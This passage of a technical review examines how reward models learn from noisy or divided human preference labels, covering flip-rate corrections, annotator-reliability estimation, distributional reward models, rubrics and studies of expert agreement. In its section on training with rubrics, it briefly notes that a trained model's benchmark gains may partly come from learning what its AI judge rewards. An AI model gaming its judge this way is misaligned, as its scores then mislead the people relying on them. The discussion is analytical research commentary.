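Averaged over both tasks and all three noise levels, this loss raised the Llama reward model's win rate from 75.5% to 79.4%, while the older correction reached 75.7%. With DPO, the older correction raised the average win rate from 71.4% to 84.7%, and the newer one reached 85.9%. These tests added uniform random label flips, the kind of noise both corrections assume.

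The researchers say a developer can safely overestimate the flip rate. Their proof assumes that every pair has one right answer, which all careful annotators would give. But if 73% of people honestly prefer a response, correcting for a 20% flip rate raises that figure to 88%, and correcting for 27% or more raises it to 100%.

The same thing happens when annotators have different values. If 84% of them prefer short answers and 16% prefer long ones, a correction that assumes 16% of labels are flipped trains the model as if everyone preferred short answers. The correction treats the minority's labels as errors, so they no longer limit how strongly the model favors short answers.

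### Estimating each annotator's reliability

In 1979 the statisticians A. P. Dawid and A. M. Skene published a way to estimate each observer's error rate when the right answers are unknown. The method can start with the majority answer for each item and count how often each observer departs from it. It then re-estimates the answers, giving more weight to observers who seem reliable, and uses the new answers to recalculate each observer's reliability. It repeats these two steps until the results settle.

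For example, two annotators who are each right 60% of the time pick response A, and one who is right 90% of the time picks B. If A and B were equally likely to be better beforehand, the two votes for A favor it by 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25 to 1, and the vote for B favors it by 9 to 1. The method therefore gives B an 80% probability of being better, even though two of the three annotators picked A.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, the method of Huang and colleagues, estimates how often each annotator answers "A", "B" or "tie" when each of these is the true answer. It drops pairs whose most likely answer is a tie, and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable annotators agree on them. The weighting is fairly mild. With the scaling constant at 1, an evenly split pair still gets a weight of 0.5, compared with 0.88 for a unanimous one.

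The researchers trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MultiPref, which has labels from 227 annotators. On Arena-Hard, a set of difficult requests, the method raised the model's win rate from 43.7% with ordinary DPO to 46.6%. It lowered the win rate of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct from 78.2% to 77.1%.

Better knowledge of the annotators may explain only part of the gains. The share of pairs classified as ties and dropped rose from 12% to 29%. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its annotators, so the researchers treated the first answer stored for every pair as one person's work, the second as another's, and so on, and results still usually improved. A comparison with DPO trained after dropping equally many disputed pairs would show how much the reliability estimates add.

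Huang and colleagues say that the inferred preference isn't meant to force a single correct answer, but the method still chooses one direction per pair and trains on it. When people's values differ, the majority largely determines what counts as true. Those in the minority then get low reliability scores, which reduces their influence on the next round of answers.

### Predicting a range of judgements

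Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell study *hidden context* in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023), meaning anything that influences an annotator's choice but is missing from the data, such as the annotator's values or judging standard. They show that an ordinary reward model handles hidden context much like a voting rule called the Borda count. The model ranks a response by how often it beats the alternatives, regardless of how much anyone gains or loses.

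Distributional reward models predict a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. One version predicts an average and a spread, and another predicts the probability of each of several score levels. Suppose half of users love a joke in a reply and half hate it, while everyone finds a plain reply acceptable. An ordinary reward model might score the two replies the same, while a distributional model could give them the same average but a much wider spread for the reply with the joke.

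The model can learn this spread even if each pair has only one label. Nearly everyone will prefer the plain reply to a terrible one, but people who hate the joke may not prefer it to the terrible reply. Others will prefer the joke even to an excellent serious reply. Across many pairs, these patterns let the model distinguish a divisive response from a mediocre one.

Careless labeling can produce some of the same patterns, because a random flip can also leave a terrible reply ranked above a decent one. A wide spread in the labels doesn't prove that people's values differ, so it is a reason to ask the same people again.

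When values differ, this approach at least keeps the disagreement visible, but the developer still has to decide how to handle it. They can train on the average, which favours responses that many people like, or on the lower end of the distribution, which avoids responses that some people hate and would probably produce fewer jokes.

### When some topics are noisier than others

A single flip rate is inaccurate if annotators make more errors on some topics than on others. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of careful annotators would prefer the better response. Suppose also that half the pairs concern facts and have a 5% flip rate, while the other half concern moral advice and have a 35% flip rate, for an average of 20%.

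| | True difference | Learned without correction | Learned after correcting for 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts | 1.39 | 1.21 | 2.94 |
| Moral advice | 1.39 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

The true differences are equal, but without a correction the reward model learns a difference about 3.3 times as large for factual pairs as for moral ones. Correcting every label for the average flip rate raises that ratio to 4.8, because it overcorrects the clean labels and undercorrects the noisy ones. Assuming a 35% flip rate for every topic doesn't help either, because it turns the 80% preference on factual pairs into certainty. A reward model trained this way would penalize a factual slip much more than bad moral advice.

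Errors would also concentrate on moral advice because the labels there carry less information. By the earlier formula, a developer would need nine times as many labels on moral advice as on facts to learn both equally well.

Wu also tested concentrated errors by swapping the labels on 30% of pairs. Swapping those with the smallest score differences nearly destroyed the reward signal, and the smaller model reversed 40% of its rankings. Swapping those with the largest differences left most of the signal intact, and the same model reversed 23%. The result is surprising and needs repeating, because under Bradley–Terry a swap should matter least when two responses are nearly equal. But it suggests that the damage from a given number of errors can depend heavily on which pairs are mislabeled.

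*When Human Preferences Flip* describes a method that uses features such as length to estimate the probability that each pair's label was flipped. This avoids assuming a single flip rate for all pairs, but if some annotators prefer short answers, the method could treat their preference as error. A safer first step would be to have the same people relabel a sample of pairs on each topic, and to assume a higher flip rate only for topics where they often contradict themselves.

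## Replacing overall judgements with descriptive questions

Developers can use corrected losses and reliability estimates to try to compensate for errors in the answers to "Which response is better?" They can also replace that question with a *rubric*, a list of narrower questions such as whether a response covers every part of the request or gets a date wrong. Annotators or an AI judge answer each question, and the developers combine the answers into a score.

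Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the usual way to combine the answers, a weighted sum:

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Here $c_j$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't, and $w_j$ is the weight of that criterion. Dividing by the total weight keeps scores comparable between prompts with long and short rubrics.

The developer can choose the weights by hand or learn them. To learn them, she collects ordinary preference labels for some pairs of responses and finds the weights that best predict those labels. Learning the weights this way can bring back the biases she wanted to avoid. If annotators like long responses, and long responses more often include an example, then the question "Does the response include an example?" will get too much weight.

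### Four questions about a recipe

Suppose a user wants a noodle recipe for a dinner where one guest is allergic to peanuts. The developer writes four yes-or-no questions and compares three responses.

| Question | Points for "yes" | Response A | Response B | Response C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does it give quantities? | 2 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Are the steps in order? | 2 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Does it give a cooking time? | 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
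| Is it free of peanuts? | 2 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Total | 7 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

Every annotator answers every question correctly. A has a higher total than B, which is sensible because B leaves the cook guessing. But C also has a higher total than B, so training on these scores favours a recipe that could kill the guest over one that is merely vague. More annotators wouldn't help, because the answers are already correct.

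The developer could raise the weight of the peanut question above 3, or give a score of zero to any recipe with peanuts. Either choice requires an evaluative judgement about how much a missing cooking time matters compared with an allergic reaction. With a rubric, the developer makes that judgement once and writes it down, instead of leaving it to the annotators.

A similar failure can occur when a question is worded in a way that makes agreement easier but the answers less useful. Annotators would agree almost perfectly on whether the word "peanut" appears in the ingredients, but a recipe with groundnut paste would pass, even though groundnut is another name for peanut. "Is this safe for the guest?" is closer to what the developer wants to know, but it is harder to answer, and annotators might well disagree about an ingredient that may contain traces of nuts.

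### Marking errors in translations

Translation researchers have compared the two approaches on the same texts. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, had professional translators mark every error in a passage and classify its type and severity. A major error counted for 5 penalty points, most minor errors for 1, and a passage too garbled to analyse for 25. Other professionals and a group of crowd workers gave the same translations overall scores from 0 to 6. The translations came from both humans and machine translation systems.

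The professionals ranked the human translations above every machine, whichever method they used. The crowd workers, who used the same scale from 0 to 6, put a machine first for Chinese to English and one of the two human translations seventh out of ten. In this experiment, therefore, changing the annotators changed the ranking more than changing the question did.

Freitag and colleagues argue that error marking is better at separating systems of similar quality. Two of their Chinese–English systems were 0.04 points apart on overall scores and 0.29 apart on error scores, but the error scale is much longer. As a share of the range between the best and worst machine translation systems, the gap was only slightly larger with error marking (about 35%) than with overall scores (about 29%).

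Agreement figures for this error marking vary widely. *Error Analysis Prompting Enables Human-Like Translation Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2023) reports pairwise agreement of about 0.584 for English–German and 0.412 for Chinese–English, and calls this significantly better than agreement on overall scores. *GPT-4 vs. Human Translators* (2024) calculates a kappa of only 0.208 for English–German annotations from the same project. The two papers must have counted matches differently, so the first figure is weak evidence that error marking is reliable in general.

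Marking errors still requires an evaluative judgement, because annotators have to decide what is bad enough to count. In *Error Span Annotation*, Kocmi, Zouhar and colleagues (2024) repeated an earlier round of error marking with different professionals. The new group marked 0.53 errors per passage, compared with 3.37 in the earlier round. When annotators returned after two months, their new marks overlapped with their old ones only 29% of the time.

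Kocmi and colleagues propose having annotators mark errors and then give an overall score from 0 to 100. Annotators assign each error one of two severity levels but don't classify its type. Scores from two separate groups using this method had a correlation of 0.482, compared with 0.281 for error marking alone. The comparison is biased towards the new method because both of its groups used the same interface, while the two error-marking groups used different ones.

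On the repeat test, the correlation was 0.403 for the combined method and 0.189 for error marking, but error marking scored higher on a rank-based measure, at 0.207 against 0.149. The researchers could not rerun the older method, which used only overall scores, so they did not establish that marking errors first makes an overall score more consistent.

The study tested whether the final overall score is necessary, since a formula could calculate a score from the marks. In both groups, the annotators' own scores had a higher rank correlation with the earlier professionals' error scores than the formula's scores did (0.227 against 0.170 in one group, and 0.250 against 0.236 in the other). This is surprising, because the earlier error scores came from much the same formula.

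Kocmi and colleagues point out that a formula can penalise one mistake twice if it affects two words, and that a long passage receives more penalties than a short one of the same quality. A person who has just marked the errors can allow for both problems.

### Telling annotators which errors matter

Developers can also improve agreement by saying more precisely what counts as an error. *Multimodal RewardBench* (Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad, 2025) tests reward models that judge responses about images. Three annotators decided whether each of two responses was correct and then which was better. In pilot rounds, some annotators objected to details that nobody could settle, such as whether a liquid on a garage floor was water or oil. The researchers then told annotators to look only for major errors and major omissions, and explained what these were.

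The share of unanimous answers about correctness rose from 61% to 75%. This is equivalent to a rise from 74% to about 83% in average agreement between pairs of the three annotators. The rate of "non-disagreement" about which response was better rose from 63% to 75%.

The second figure matters more here because that question remained evaluative. Agreement on it improved about as much as agreement on correctness, so a clearer standard can improve agreement even when the overall question is kept. Detailed guidelines had a similar effect on hate-speech labels. However, the instructions changed in several ways at once, and better judgement may not explain the whole increase. Annotators who ignore small errors will call more responses correct, and annotators tend to be unanimous more often when one answer becomes much more common.

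### Physicians and medical criteria

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, tests medical answers against criteria that physicians wrote. Physicians also graded responses against 34 of these criteria, and their grades can be used to measure how well experts agree on narrow yes-or-no questions. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades from 186 physicians. Each case was one response checked against one criterion, and nearly all cases had exactly two graders. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

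Agreement was about 78%, but 77% of all grades were "met", so chance alone would produce agreement of about 65%. Kappa is therefore a little under 0.4, slightly lower than the kappa of about 0.44 for overall preferences between Reddit summaries. Medical answers and Reddit summaries are too different for the two kappas to be ranked. Still, these figures provide no evidence that splitting a judgement into criteria produces exceptional agreement, even among experts.

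One reason may be that the criteria are themselves mostly evaluative. Borgohain and Mariathas had three AI models classify them. By majority vote, about 70% were normative, although the models agreed only moderately with each other. Physicians disagreed slightly more on the more normative criteria, but normative wording, criterion length and response length together explained only 1.2% of the variation in disagreement.

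Missing information had a clearer effect. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no uncertainty and 13.4% where the medicine was uncertain but the information was complete. In these last cases, physicians may have recognised the uncertainty and agreed that a good response should state it. This fits the earlier evidence that people agree when the item and the question together determine the answer.

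Borgohain and Mariathas also attribute 81.8% of the variation in grades to case-by-case noise in physicians' judgements. That figure is too high because their model's residual also includes real differences between responses. Estimated from how often two physicians disagree, the share is closer to 61%. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't separate lasting differences of opinion between physicians from inconsistency in each physician's own grading.

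High agreement about a rubric can also be uninformative. Physicians who reviewed criteria for *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese version of the test, gave the same verdict 93.7% of the time. Kappa was still near zero because they approved almost all the criteria, which another physician had already vetted.

A descriptive question does not guarantee agreement either. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026), physicians agreed less on how difficult a question was than on whether an answer was correct. Difficulty has no agreed cut-off, and the verbosity and complexity ratings in HelpSteer2 had the same problem.

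### Training on rubrics

Developers used narrower questions in dialogue training before rubrics became common. In 2022, DeepMind's Sparrow project broke good dialogue down into rules and asked people about each rule separately, while still collecting preferences. In OpenAI's Rule Based Rewards, from 2024, a language model checked responses against rules, such as a ban on judgemental refusals. Many rubric methods from 2025 and 2026 instead use a new list of criteria for each prompt. An AI judge usually applies the list, so improvement in the trained model is not evidence that people would agree on whether a response meets the criteria.

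Gunjal and colleagues had language models write a rubric of 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt, mostly with a reference answer to work from. They then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and scientific questions. Compared with training on a judge's direct scores from 1 to 10, the best rubric method produced relative gains of up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

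In a separate experiment, they varied what the judge had in front of it during training and tested the results on 1,000 HealthBench conversations.

| Information given to the judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| No rubric or reference answer | 23.9% |
| Reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written by people | 34.8% |
| Rubric written with a reference answer | 35.9% |

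Giving the judge a rubric helped a good deal, but so did giving it a good reference answer. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the reference answer alone, but the difference was 0.3 points. HealthBench also scores responses with rubrics, and in the main experiment GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and testing. Some of the gain on HealthBench may therefore come from the model learning what that judge rewards. The smaller gain on GPQA-Diamond is more convincing in this respect, because that benchmark's questions have known answers.

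For the rubric methods in the table, the judge read the whole rubric and then gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that this worked better overall than adding up separate answers with fixed weights, and Kocmi and colleagues found much the same with human translators. In both cases, the list seems to work better as preparation for an overall judgement than as a replacement for it.

*Open Rubric System* (2026) also keeps an element of overall judgement, since its judge compares two responses under a rubric adapted to them instead of scoring each response one criterion at a time. According to the survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), rubrics extend reinforcement learning to tasks without checkable answers and add to the reward on tasks that have them. For example, a rubric can penalise bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer.

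AI judges can also apply the same rubric differently. In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026), Claude agreed with physicians on 91% of scores for a set of emergency cases, slightly more than the 88% agreement between physicians. But on a set of diagnostic cases, physicians and Gemini both gave an average score of 74%, while GPT-5 gave the same responses an average of 59%. A developer who trained a model using GPT-5's scores would apply a much stricter standard than the physicians did.

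An AI judge's score also depends on which physicians it is compared with. In *ClinConsensus* (2026), which tests Chinese medical models, one judge scored 0.779 against one group of physicians and 0.738 against another, on a measure that gives equal weight to met and unmet criteria.

### When the rule is clear and the verdict still shifts

The recipe rubric failed because of a badly chosen weight. Balagopalan and colleagues found that a combined verdict can differ from people's direct judgement even when there are no weights to choose. Their codes for clothing, school meals, pets and online comments each listed three features, any one of which was a violation. For example, a dog violated the pet code if it was large, badly groomed or aggressive.

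Each of the four settings had 2,000 images or comments, and 20 crowd workers labelled every item in each condition. When workers answered only the factual questions, the researchers recorded a violation if a worker reported at least one feature. If the workers who judged violations directly had checked for the same features, the two sets of verdicts should have matched closely.

The share of workers whose answers amounted to a violation differed between the conditions by an average of about 10 percentage points per item for clothing and comments, and about 20 points for meals and pets. These averages count differences in either direction, but in most cases the descriptive answers produced more violations. The net increase was less than 8 points for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points for meals and pets.

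Some of the excess could come from errors accumulating across features. If workers wrongly report each absent feature 5% of the time, and these errors are independent, the rule will count 14% of answers about acceptable items as violations. But the gap also appeared for nearly every individual feature, so accumulated errors can't fully explain it.

The researchers also tested each item separately. The two conditions differed significantly on 37.8% of the meals but only 3.5% of the comments. The test has a false-positive rate of up to 5%, so the result for individual comments could be due to chance. Significant differences were more common among disputed items, reaching 63% for disputed meals. The researchers had picked items where at least one feature was arguably present, so the shift might be smaller in a random sample.

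The gap also remained for the third group of workers, who were told the setting for the factual questions. They knew, for example, that the issue was whether clothes suited an office or school, or whether a meal was "healthy and wholesome".

For meals and pets, the added context did not significantly change the descriptive answers. For comments, it widened the gap, raising the share of significantly different items from about 4% to 10%.

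Workers' ignorance of the consequences could still explain part of the gap. Even those who knew that a dog should suit a small flat didn't know that their answer would count as a verdict against the dog. In further checks, the results did not change significantly when the question was about compliance instead of violation, or when workers named the features before giving their verdict.

### The cost in model accuracy

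Balagopalan and colleagues then trained image and text models on each kind of label and tested how well the models predicted direct judgements of new items. Models trained on the descriptive labels were less accurate and more often predicted violations where people saw none. The average loss in accuracy was as large as that from adding 20% to 40% label noise or removing 50% to 95% of the data.

The comparison with label noise conveys how large the loss is, but not that these errors mostly go in one direction. A larger dataset would therefore only teach the model the stricter standard more precisely.

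The test also treated direct judgements as the correct answers. A model trained on direct judgements would presumably do worse at predicting the descriptive labels. The accuracy figures therefore measure how much accuracy is lost when a model is trained on one question and used to answer another.

### A shift is not a lack of consistency

These results concern *validity*, which is whether labels measure what the developer wants to know. They don't show that people answer one question more reliably than the other. Suppose 60% of workers say that a dog is large and 40% say that it breaks the pet code. Two workers will agree 0.6² + 0.4² = 52% of the time on either question, but the majority answer implies a violation on the first question and no violation on the second.

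The gap between descriptive answers and direct judgements could even grow as the descriptive answers become more reliable. If a building's managers defined "large" as over 25 kilograms and gave annotators the dogs' weights, the annotators would agree almost perfectly on size. But people judging directly might still excuse a gentle dog of 26 kilograms, and almost every descriptive answer would then contradict them.

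The study also doesn't test preference labels. Its workers decided whether single items broke a short written code, which is a much narrower task than choosing the better of two responses. With preferences, there is usually no agreed rule for combining features into an overall judgement, so a developer has to worry about how to weight the features as well as about the shift.

### Whether direct judgement is the right target

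A developer might reply that the direct judgements need correcting. If a school bans meals with too much sugar, and staff let borderline meals through because refusing them feels harsh, the stricter descriptive labels may be closer to what the school intended. Similarly, annotators who choose a confident false answer over a hesitant correct one are expressing a real preference, but a developer would be right not to train on it.

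Balagopalan and colleagues accept that the aim may be to correct human judgement, but doubt that a "just the facts" approach is the way to do it, because facts can be biased too. For instance, one widely debated system for predicting reoffending learned from records of rearrest, which are a biased measure of who reoffends. The researchers recommend collecting direct judgements under conditions that reduce bias, and admit that this costs much more.

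The researchers also call it an open question whether people should settle the facts and then apply the rule, or judge first and then give reasons. Many institutions judge first. Justices of the US Supreme Court vote on a case before one of them writes the reasons, and juries don't usually report their findings of fact before the verdict. The researchers see no obvious mistake here for automation to correct.

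Those examples show that judging first is a respectable practice, but not that leniency in doubtful cases is right. That depends on the purpose of the rule and on whom a mistake would harm. It seems reasonable to give a dog's owner the benefit of the doubt, but not to treat a recipe as safe when it may contain peanuts.

### Choosing the question for the purpose

If a system is supposed to predict what people would decide, the developer needs direct judgements from those people. For example, if a forum wants its moderation to match its members' sense of what is acceptable, descriptive labels would probably make the system too strict. Direct judgements also suit matters of taste. An annotator can say which of two jokes is funnier, but a list of the jokes' features is unlikely to replace her answer.

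Descriptive labels are better when the standard is explicit and the developer wants every case treated alike, as with a weight limit for dogs or a required warning on a medicine. They are also useful for faults that an overall impression can hide, such as a false date in a fluent answer. The annotator who checks the date should not also rate the response, since annotators who dislike a response tend to find errors in it.

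For most chatbot responses, the developer wants both factual accuracy and a sensible balance of other qualities. Annotators could first mark the errors and then make an overall choice, and the developer could store both answers. If she wants to train on a combined score instead, she can first collect direct judgements on a few hundred of the same items and compare the two averages. A shift as large as the 15 to 20 points for meals and pets should be visible even in a sample that small, before training begins.
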